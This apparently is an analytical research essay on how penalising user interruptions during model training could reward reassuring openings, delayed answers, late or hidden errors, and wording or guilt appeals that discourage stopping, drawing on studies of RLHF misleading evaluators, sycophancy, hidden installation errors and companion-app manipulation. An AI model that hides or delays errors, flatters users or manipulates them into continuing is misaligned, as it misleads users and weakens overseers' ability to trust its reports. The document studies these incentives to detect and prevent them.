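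One example involves an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. A person who sees no error might suspect that the agent hid one or assume that it never attempted the installation. In one test, the simulated person thought these equally likely, and the agent still learned to hide errors. In another, the agent printed long logs that the person didn't want, because the person could too easily mistake a successful installation with little log output for one that was never attempted.

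The theorem covers comparisons of finished work, so it does not apply directly to stops, but the condition behind it carries over because people in both cases reward or punish what they see. Lang and colleagues note that the gap would disappear if the person knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly. Users who notice that a certain kind of opening tends to precede bad answers may begin to stop responses that open that way, which would restore some of the link between stops and quality. They would have to keep learning as the model's behavior changed with each new version.

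The link is strongest where mistakes are obvious as they happen. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, one user saw an agent running installation commands when the task was to edit a document, and could tell something was wrong without knowing the final result.

### How strong the pressure is

One can reasonably argue that all of this matters little in practice. Stops are rare. Anthropic reports that even experienced users of Claude Code interrupt only about 9% of turns. Developers also train on many other rewards, and the usual objective penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point.

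The rarity of stops limits how much the model can gain by avoiding them. If users stop 5% of responses, avoiding every stop would raise $S$ by only five percentage points. By comparison, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly could gain up to 30 points from a reward for correctness.

A model can still learn a small improvement if it has enough traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a version that users stop 5% of the time and one they stop 4% of the time, at the 5% significance level, you need about 6,700 responses from each. A product with Tab's traffic would collect that many in seconds, although a real model has to sort out many such differences at once. In their account of Cursor's Composer model, Jackson and colleagues report that signals from live use are noisy and require large batches.

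A low overall stop rate can also hide people who press stop often. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Only 2% of the users gave positive feedback to harmful responses. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in the conversation and behaved harmfully only with them. They gave feedback directly and predictably, which makes them easier to learn from than people who occasionally press stop. Still, a model that can tell impatient users from patient ones could learn to treat them differently, even if the average stop rate is low.

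Other rewards give better protection, but only if they measure what the stop penalty might damage. A strong reward for correct answers would outweigh a small gain from writing a wrong one. But if two answers are equally correct and differ only in order or tone, that reward is the same for both, and even a lightly weighted penalty can determine which one training favors.

The balance among rewards can also shift unintentionally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Most pre-release tests had looked good. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear from this episode how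 much the user feedback contributed.

With the drift penalty included, the training objective has a known solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each version by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the version's expected reward and $\beta$ is now the strength of the drift penalty. If the model initially writes a version 5% of the time, and that version finishes one percentage point more often than the alternative, training with $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ raises its share to only about 6%. With $\beta=0.01$, the share reaches 28%.

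A strong limit therefore works, at least in a single round of training. If the developer then starts another round from the new model, the drift accumulates. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ also bring the share to 28%. A company that releases a new version every five hours could complete them in about two days.

The limit also does not favor good changes over bad ones. In the example with the wrong command, the differences in $S$ are much larger, and after one round at $\beta=0.1$ the model puts the wrong command last in 48% of its answers and writes the right command in 3%.

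Pressure from live use can change a commercial product, as it did with Composer. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that this would have sharply reduced how often the model edited code if left unchecked. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

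## Putting reassurance first and the answer last

A response can open with text that makes the user more willing to wait, such as "This is a common problem and there is a reliable fix." A stop penalty can reward such a sentence even if it adds nothing to the answer. The penalty can also favor giving the useful part late, since a user who already has the answer has less reason to keep reading.

### Why reassurance pays most at the start

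If a response has five parts and the user has a 5% chance of stopping it at each one, it finishes with probability $0.95^5=0.774$. The reward is 1 for finishing and −1 for being stopped, so the expected reward is 2 × 0.774 − 1 = 0.55.

Now add a reassuring sentence that lowers the stop probability to 3% from that point on, and leave the substance unchanged. If the sentence opens part $k$, the probability of finishing is

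$$S_k=0.95^{\,k-1}\times0.97^{\,6-k}$$

The expected reward is 0.72 if the reassuring sentence opens the response, 0.65 if it opens the third part, and 0.58 if it opens the last. The sentence has no effect on users who stop before reaching it, so it raises the expected reward less the later it appears.

Reassurance also makes the response longer. If it adds a sixth part at the start, the user has one more chance to stop, and the reward falls from 0.72 to 0.67, still well above 0.55. In this example, a useless extra part increases the reward overall if it brings the stop probability below about 4.2%.

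Real readers probably make many of their decisions early, which would favor the opening even more. In *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time* (2010), Liu, White and Dumais treated leaving a web page like the failure of a machine part. They found "negative aging", meaning that the longer a visitor had stayed on a page, the less likely they were to leave in the next moment. Visitors seemed to screen a page quickly and examine it in detail only if it passed.

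Suppose readers of chat responses do the same, and the stop probabilities are 12%, 6%, 3%, 2% and 2%. The response still finishes 77% of the time. If reassurance again cuts the later probabilities by two-fifths, it still adds 0.17 to the reward when it opens the response. At the third part it adds only 0.04, compared with 0.10 when the stops were evenly spread.

Eye-tracking data also suggest that openings matter, though where people look doesn't show what persuades them. Chang and colleagues recorded where crowd workers looked as they read chatbot answers. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest, and they spent more time there when the response was longer. Some read partway and then went back, and some barely read the response at all.

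It is uncertain whether reassurance makes people less likely to stop a response. The nearest evidence is about confident wording. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. With hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants' stated trust in the system hardly changed.

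Some of the explanations had no planted error, so part of this drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest where the explanation left out a necessary step. The confident wording ran through the whole explanation, and the participants had no stop button, so the experiment makes it plausible that a confident opening would reduce stops but gives no estimate of how much.

### Why a useful answer can lower the reward

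As the data on coding agents showed, some users stop because they already have what they need. To see how this affects the position of the answer, let $a$ be the chance that a user stops at each part up to and including the one with the answer, and $b$ the chance at each part after it. If the answer is in part $k$ of five,

$$S=(1-a)^k(1-b)^{5-k}$$

With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at 10%, a response that answers in the first part finishes 62% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.25. Moving the answer to the last part raises these figures to 77% and 0.55. The penalty treats a response as a failure even if the user recovered the file in ten seconds and then pressed stop, so the model earns more reward by making that user wait.

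The penalty favors delaying the answer only when $b$ is greater than $a$. If waiting for an answer annoys people more than extra text does, the penalty favors answering early. Anthropic's breakdown of interruptions doesn't show how often users stop before and after an answer appears, so it doesn't settle which annoys people more. A developer could find out by marking where the answer appears in a sample of logged responses and comparing the stop rates before and after that point.

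The penalty alone would still favor answering in the first part and ending there. That response scores 0.90 here and is what the user wants for a simple question. The model gains an incentive to hold the answer back when another reward requires a full explanation.

Reassurance can turn a penalty that favors early answers into one that favors late ones. Suppose users are impatient, with $a$ at 8% and $b$ at 6%. The expected reward is then 0.44 with the answer first and 0.32 with the answer last. If an opening reassurance lowers $a$ to 4.8% and has no effect on users who already have the answer, the expected reward becomes 0.49 with the answer first and 0.56 with the answer last. A model that has learned to reassure users can therefore earn more reward by delaying the answer, even if delaying it would have lowered the reward before.

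### Three openings to one question

The table compares three ways to open a five-part response to the user who wants to recover a deleted file. The assumed chance of stopping at each part is 5% until the user has the answer and 10% afterward. The confident preamble lowers the 5% to 3%, and the caveat raises the chance of stopping at the first part to 12%.

| Opening | Position of the answer | Probability of finishing | Expected reward |
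|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "Look in the trash folder." | Part 1 | 62% | 0.25 |
| Confident preamble: "Good news, this is easy to fix, and I'll take you through it." | Part 5 | 86% | 0.72 |
| Early caveat: "Don't save anything else to that disk, or you may overwrite the file." | Part 2 | 61% | 0.22 |

The preamble scores highest, although it is the least useful of the three sentences to someone who stops after reading it. The caveat scores lowest, but it may be the most urgent if the user has already emptied the trash. Some people would stop the response because they had understood the warning and wanted to close their other programs.

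The 12% is a guess, and an early caveat might have the opposite effect. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased people's trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. Users may be more patient with a model's warnings if they learn that the warnings appear only when there is a reason for them.

A reassuring opening is honest if the model has grounds for it when it writes it and expresses no more confidence than its record on similar questions justifies. For example, "If you haven't emptied the trash, your file is almost certainly still there" calms the user with the relevant fact and states the condition it depends on. The model has no grounds for saying "Good news, this is easy to fix" if it doesn't know whether the user has emptied the trash.

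The timing matters because a model may write its opening before it has worked out the answer. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Think, When to Speak* that each visible token is a public commitment that later text has to fit. If the first sentence says the fix will be easy, the model may then steer the rest of the response toward an easy fix. Reasoning privately before showing any text at least lets the model check that claim first.

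Models often convey uncertainty poorly even without a stop penalty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the confidence models express often fails to match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were, and another in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If anxious users are also the most easily persuaded by reassurance to wait, a stop penalty would add to this tendency.

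A developer can test for the problem by grouping responses by their opening and checking how often each group is correct. If confident openings become more common during training but the answers that follow don't become more accurate, the model has learned to reassure people without better grounds.

### Meta's training on Love reactions

Meta has shown in a live product that training on users' approval can change a model's tone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes the experiment, which used as its signal the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a small model on a million logged examples, a tenth of them with a Love reaction, to predict whether a response would get one.

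They then trained a larger model, Llama 3 70B, with this prediction as one of three rewards. The other two were helpfulness and safety scores from other models, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Only the weight on Love differed between versions. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
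|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 Love reactions per 100,000 messages to 128.

The most visible change was a more positive tone, with more exclamation marks. The average length changed by no more than 2%. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

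The aggressive version also overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Meta rewarded approval and did not penalize stops, so its experiment doesn't show what a stop penalty would do. Love reactions often come at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye. Stops come while the text is still appearing, so penalizing them would be more likely to affect openings. Still, the moderate version shows that a user signal with a weight of only 0.1 can noticeably change how a model writes, even alongside much stronger rewards for helpfulness and safety.

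### Scoring responses cut at random points

A developer can also cut responses off at random points and score what the user would have received by then. Users decide when to stop a response partly based on what they read, so a model can delay a stop by changing its wording. The timing of a random cut doesn't depend on the text, so reassurance can't delay it.

Suppose the cut is equally likely to come after each of the five parts, and the visible text scores 1 if it contains the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Of the three openings above, the direct answer would average 1.0, the early caveat 0.8 and the confident preamble 0.2, which moves the preamble from best to worst. A scorer that also gave credit for the warning about the disk would rate the early caveat higher.

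Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model on mathematics problems in this way. The model reasons privately for up to 8,000 tokens before it answers. The researchers cut the reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had the model give its best answer from each shortened version, and checked the answers automatically. The objective is

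$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{4}P_j\,r(z_{\le b_j})$$

Here $z_{\le b_j}$ is the reasoning up to cut $j$, $r$ is how often that reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $P_j$ is the probability of the cut. Training scores all four cuts and weights each score by the cut's probability, which gives the same average as drawing one cut at random. With equal probabilities, reasoning that supports the right answer from the second cut onward scores 0.75, while reasoning that supports it only at the last cut scores 0.25.

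The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, first across 32 different cutoffs and then with the full 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Average over 32 cutoffs | Full length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, scored only at full length | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, four equally likely cuts | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The new method beats GRPO by 3.0 points across the cutoffs, but the cuts account for only 1.1 of those points. The rest comes from other changes to the training, such as practicing the final answer separately from the reasoning. The cuts barely lowered the score at full length. In a separate comparison, scoring the cuts shortened the model's reasoning and improved its accuracy, whereas a direct penalty on length shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy.

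Qi and colleagues limited each answer after a cut to 128 tokens. Without a limit, the score for the unfinished text would also reflect work that the model did after the cut. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted existing models, which had no such training, at different points in their private reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Later cuts mostly led to better answers, so unfinished reasoning has some value that a developer can measure. But on harder problems, models that had to stop early often continued reasoning inside the final answer, which could be up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in code comments.

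Wu and colleagues also tried asking models to hurry. On hard problems, some stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Pressure to produce something early can therefore make the result worse.

In these experiments the model could still write an answer after the cut, but a user who stops a chat response gets only what is already on the screen. Work on visible partial answers is therefore more relevant. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to alternate private reasoning with visible answers to parts of a problem. In their smaller model, the first visible answer appeared about 17% of the way through the output, compared with 88% under standard training.

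Rewarding every correct partial answer lowered that model's average accuracy from 41.6% to 39.2%, probably because it learned to get easy steps right rather than the final result. The researchers then gave the extra reward only when the final answer was also correct and training was going well, and they made it larger for earlier steps. Accuracy rose to 50.1%. Meta's researchers similarly suggest counting Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high.

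Wei and colleagues dealt with premature answers by building training examples in which each visible passage appears only once the private reasoning supports it. One of their measures of delay doesn't count generic acknowledgments such as "Sure, I can help" as progress. On a competition mathematics test, their smaller model answered 80.0% of problems correctly, compared with 73.8% after standard training, and the average wait between visible passages fell from 21,316 tokens to 8,519. A larger model also showed its work sooner but was slightly less accurate than with standard training (79.2% against 80.6%).

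Most of these tests use problems with a single correct answer, which makes partial work easy to score. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues extended the idea to trip planning, where an unfinished plan can already be useful. They found that models could learn to produce better intermediate solutions by comparing their own attempts. For ordinary chat, a developer would need a judge that can tell whether the first two sentences have helped the user and that doesn't count a confident preamble as progress.

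## Holding back visible errors until late in a response

Readers have fewer chances to stop a response when its error comes late, as the example of the wrong command showed. How much a model gains by delaying an error depends on how often readers notice it and how the developer scores the response when they notice it late.

### What one error costs at each position

Suppose a response contains one error, and a reader who reaches it notices it 60% of the time. If the error comes midway, a reader who notices it presses stop, and the response scores −1. If it comes in the last part, the response finishes before the reader can react, so a reader who notices it complains in the next message, and the developer gives the response 0. Wherever the error comes, if the reader doesn't notice it, the response scores 1, as a correct one would.

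| Version | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Error midway | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 | −0.2 |
| Error in the last part | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |
| No error | 1 | 1 |

Correcting the error earns the most, so training favors correction when the model can manage it. When it can't, delay is the best remaining option. (A model can also leave out the risky part, as Cursor's Composer did when it put off difficult edits.)

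Delaying a statement also raises the expected score when the statement is only sometimes wrong. Suppose the model writes a recovery command that is right with probability $q$. Placing the command last instead of midway raises the expected score by $0.6(1-q)$, which is 0.3 if the command is right half the time and 0.06 if it is right nine times in ten. Training would tend to move the kinds of content that are often wrong, perhaps commands, dates and version numbers, later in the response, and have little effect on where other content appears.

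The model has less incentive to correct an error that comes late in a response. Correcting an error midway through raises the score by 1.2, but correcting one in the last part raises it by only 0.6.

### When delay stops paying

Let $d$ be the chance that a reader notices the error. Write $r_{\text{stop}}$ for the score of a stopped response, $r_{\text{late}}$ for a finished response with a noticed error, and $r_{\text{missed}}$ for a response whose error nobody notices. The gain from delay is the late score minus the early one:

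$$\left[d\,r_{\text{late}}+(1-d)\,r_{\text{missed}}\right]-\left[d\,r_{\text{stop}}+(1-d)\,r_{\text{missed}}\right]=d\,(r_{\text{late}}-r_{\text{stop}})$$

In the example, the gain from delaying the error is 0.6 × (0 − (−1)) = 0.6. The gain disappears if a stopped response scores the same as a finished one with a noticed error. If both score −1, the expected score of a response with the error is −0.2, whether the error comes early or late. If both score 0, it is 0.4 in either case.

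Equal scores are hard to achieve because the log records every stop but records a late discovery only if the reader mentions it. Suppose the developer sets both scores to 0, but half of the readers who notice a late error close the window without complaining, and the developer counts those responses as successes. The late error then has an expected score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the early one.

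The training method can add to the incentive to delay visible errors. Some methods average a penalty over the length of the text, which makes it smaller for late stops. Others discount later rewards, as Luo and colleagues did with their robots. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1 that arrives 50 steps later counts as only −0.61. Language model training usually doesn't use this discount.

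### When readers pay less attention at the end

The calculation so far assumes that readers are equally alert throughout. Suppose instead that they notice an error 60% of the time midway but only 30% of the time in the last part, and that the developer has set both scores to 0. The early error then gets an average score of 0.4 and the late one gets 0.7, so delaying the error again leads to a higher score.

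To cancel this gain, the developer would have to score a late discovery at −1 and a stop at 0. The late error would then score an average of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, the same as the early one. But the right adjustment depends on how quickly readers lose attention, which probably varies with the reader and the subject.

One such measurement comes from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the reviewers.

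One bug denied a discount to a group of customers who should have received it. When its file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 when its file came last (36%). The other bug made a program apply the wrong shipping cost. Reviewers found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most believed that a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

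The discount bug's detection rates are close to the invented percentages above. If both scores are 0, the bug's rates would give an early error 0.39 and a late one 0.64.

The effect looks weaker outside the laboratory. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 sets of proposed changes from 182 software projects. They found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. Only large changes have a 30th file, so change size may explain part of this gap.

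A chat response is also much shorter than a code review, so its readers should tire less. Some may read the end most carefully because they skip ahead to the result. If readers notice 80% of errors there and both scores are 0, a late error earns 0.2, less than the 0.4 for an early one. But under the original scores, delaying an error earns a higher score no matter how alert readers are. Even a late error that every reader notices earns 0, compared with −0.2 for the early error.

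### What the delay costs the user

If readers notice errors equally often whether they come early or late, delaying an error mainly wastes readers' time. In a five-part answer, moving an error from part 2 to part 5 makes everyone who notices it read three more parts before reaching it. They lose little if those parts are useful on their own.

Users lose more if the other parts depend on the error. Suppose the answer about the deleted file wrongly assumes the user has Windows. A Mac user can stop at once if the assumption appears in the first part, but if it becomes clear only in the last part, they will have read four parts of useless instructions and may have tried some of them.

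People also act on a response before it ends. Someone might install the recommended recovery software while the text is still arriving, and the installation could overwrite the deleted file. If they learn only at the end that the software can't read their type of disk, they have taken that risk for nothing. A coding agent may build later edits on the mistake before the user sees it.

When readers pay less attention toward the end of a response, delaying a visible error also leaves more of them misinformed. In the example with both scores at 0, delay raises the share of readers who miss the error from 40% to 70%. Those additional readers account for the entire gain in reward.

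### Moving an error, hiding it and admitting it late

A model can also leave an error in place and make it harder to see, for instance by burying a wrong command in a long block of code. Or it can wait until the end to admit doubt. The table uses the original scores again, on the assumption that readers respond to an admission as they would to noticing the error themselves.

| Version | Expected score |
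|---|---|
| Error midway, noticed by 60% | −0.2 |
| Error moved to the last part, noticed by 60% | 0.4 |
| Error midway but harder to see, noticed by 30% | 0.4 |
| Error midway, admission beside it | −1 |
| Error midway, admission in the last part | −0.6 |

Moving the error later and hiding it earn the model the same score here, but they need different remedies. Giving stops and late complaints the same score removes the gain from moving the error if readers stay equally alert throughout the response. The model would still gain from hiding the error, because it scores higher when fewer people notice, wherever the error appears.

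A late admission at least tells the user the truth, though it may come after they have acted. The penalty lowers the model's score for any admission, and most of all for an early one. If another reward requires the model to disclose its doubts, it scores higher by disclosing them at the end. With both scores at 0, an admission earns 0 wherever it appears, so the model no longer has an incentive to postpone it, but silence still earns 0.4. These figures exaggerate the problem, since many real readers would keep reading after an honest warning.

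### Errors that belong at the end

Some errors come late for good reasons. A proof might establish three smaller results and then combine them in a doubtful final step. That step depends on the earlier results, so moving it forward would make the proof hard to follow. The model can still open with a warning, such as "I'm not sure the last step holds when the set is infinite," so that the reader can check that step first.

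This is possible only if the model has identified the problem before it starts writing. If it finds the gap only at the final step, it can't admit it any earlier. A late warning is harder to justify when the model has worked through the proof privately before showing any text.

Putting a risky step last can also protect the user. An agent that moves a company's records to a new database should delete the old copy only after checking the new one. If the deletion is a mistake, the error comes late, but the user has had the most time to prevent it. A developer who penalized all late errors would discourage this order.

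A developer can allow for such cases by comparing responses to the same prompts before and after training. The doubtful step of the proof would come last in both sets of responses. But in a list of independent tips, which can go in any order, wrong tips might move from the middle of the list to near the bottom while their number stays the same. That would be good evidence that training had taught the model to delay them.

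### Whether training makes errors harder to notice

Researchers had suspected for years that a model trained on human approval would learn to appear correct even when it was wrong. Most demonstrations used prompts, data or rewards designed to produce misleading behavior. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such behavior under what they considered ordinary training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for human judgment.

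They used two tasks. In one, a small model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run it and write their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

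| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not careless.

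After training, the models' errors were harder to see. The reading model had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. Training made its arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of those tests, while faulty programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

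This is evidence of hiding errors, not of moving them. The evaluators judged finished work, and nobody could stop it partway.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which challenged the experiment. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the stories. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' limited information was part of the design.

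Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, they didn't see reward rise while accuracy fell, so a lack of information doesn't always lead to misleading answers.

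They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short, and that the model could write no more than 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for why the programs became harder to read.

The dispute fits the example at the start of this section, in which correcting an error gets the most reward, but hiding or delaying it increases reward when the model can't correct it. When it had the full story, the model could find the right answer, and training made it more accurate. The original results are therefore most relevant to questions that a model can't yet answer well.

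Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They distinguish this from feedback by paid annotators, and stopping a response is a form of user feedback.

### Whether early errors cost more trust

An early error can also hurt a response indirectly. A reader who notices it but keeps going may trust the rest less and stop at the next small problem. Several experiments have tested whether early errors damage trust more than later ones, but all of them used a series of separate outputs rather than one continuous text.

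In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier. Twenty-one of the labels were wrong. One group saw all the wrong labels first, and the other saw them last. Participants rated their trust after every five images. The researchers analyzed data from 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology.

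Among the people with training, those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average, and their trust stayed low even when the labels became correct. Only eight of the 27 said their trust had grown. Those who saw the correct labels first began with more trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. The order made no significant difference for novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy in both groups. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices may have been unable to recognize the errors. If so, a model would gain more from delaying errors when its readers are experts, because they are the ones likely to stop it.

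Later experiments measured whether people followed a system's advice, which is closer to a decision to keep reading. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), an early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. The difference disappeared when people had more control over how they used the predictions. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but only early errors significantly reduced how much people followed the advice.

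Other studies have found that late errors do more harm. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues argue in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* that a failure affects people's judgment of a robot most when it is the last thing they see the robot do. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 classified images each, with at most one error. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last. This effect appeared mainly among people playing the role of military operators. Across all conditions, trust averaged 3.11 after an error at the beginning and 3.01 after one at the end.

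When trust was measured may explain part of the disagreement. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only after the last image, when an early error was well in the past and the system had no chance to make up for a late one. People decide whether to stop a response while they are still reading, so measurements taken during a task are more relevant to a stop penalty. A rating at the end of a response is closer to what Freel and colleagues measured. A developer who used both stops and ratings might find that moving a severe error to the end reduced stops but also lowered ratings.

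## Wording that discourages interruption

Besides moving an error, a model can add words that make readers less likely to press stop, while leaving the content and its order unchanged. Wording discourages interruption if it lowers the stop probability without improving what the reader gets. This definition is based only on the text's effect. One example is unfounded reassurance at the start of a response.

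A developer could test whether a sentence discourages interruption by deleting it from a random half of the responses that contain it. If users stop the shortened responses more often, and those responses are just as useful as the full ones, then the sentence discourages interruption.

### Forms it can take

In the answer about the deleted file, the model might write, "The trick that most people miss comes at the end." This promise can keep people reading even if there is no trick, because they only find that out at the end. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable AI behavior, checks for such cliffhangers, which include deliberately withholding information that the assistant could give at once.

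An agent can warn, "If you stop me now, you'll lose the files I've recovered so far." The user has no quick way to check this. The warning may even be true because the agent keeps all the files in memory until the end, when it could have saved each one as it recovered it and been safe to stop at any time. If the warning deters users from stopping the agent, a stop penalty favors keeping files in memory, and a developer who checks only whether warnings are accurate would miss the problem.

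Other wording relies on manners or sympathy. "Please let me finish before you try anything" is a direct request to wait. "I've worked so hard on this for you" appeals to the user's feelings but contains no information about the file.

A response can also end before the user has time to react. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token answer finishes in two seconds, when someone who reads four words a second has read only eight words. Similarly, an agent that deletes 500 files with one fast command leaves the user no time to press Escape, whereas deleting them in batches would give several chances to object.

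The penalty can also discourage text that invites interruption. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it works. If a developer counted each redirection as a stop, the model would get more reward by not showing a plan.

### Warnings that users need

Some text keeps people reading for good reasons. Suppose an answer about replacing a light switch includes the warning "Don't touch any wires yet, because step 4 explains how to check that the power is off." A user who stopped reading at step 3 and started work could be electrocuted. The warning lowers the stop probability, but it also improves the answer, so it falls outside the definition.

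A better answer would put the power check first, so the user could stop reading at any point with less danger. But if the warning keeps people reading, the stop penalty may favor the badly ordered answer. Some warnings of this kind are needed even in a well-ordered answer. While the switch is out of the wall, the wires are bare, and the user needs to know not to turn the power back on before reading how to cover them.

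The penalty also tends to favor vague signposts to a caveat. If an answer begins, "These steps are for Windows. If you have a Mac, go to the last paragraph," each reader can decide how much to read. If it points to the same caveat with "There's an important exception at the end," everyone keeps reading in case the exception applies to them.

Comparing the model before and after training can reveal delayed errors, and it can also show whether the model's warnings match real risks. If the model warned of lost work in 2% of tasks before training and 10% after, either it now warns less honestly or it now works in a way that makes interruptions more likely to lose work.

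### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The best evidence that such wording works comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. No reply from Flourish, a wellness app, discouraged the user from leaving. Across the other five apps, 37.4% of replies did, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz.

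The researchers sorted these replies into six tactics. The chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, offer a reason to stay, claim that leaving would hurt it, press for an answer, ignore the goodbye and carry on, or act as if the user couldn't leave without permission.

They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of the tactics, and each person could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

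| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterward | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 70 |

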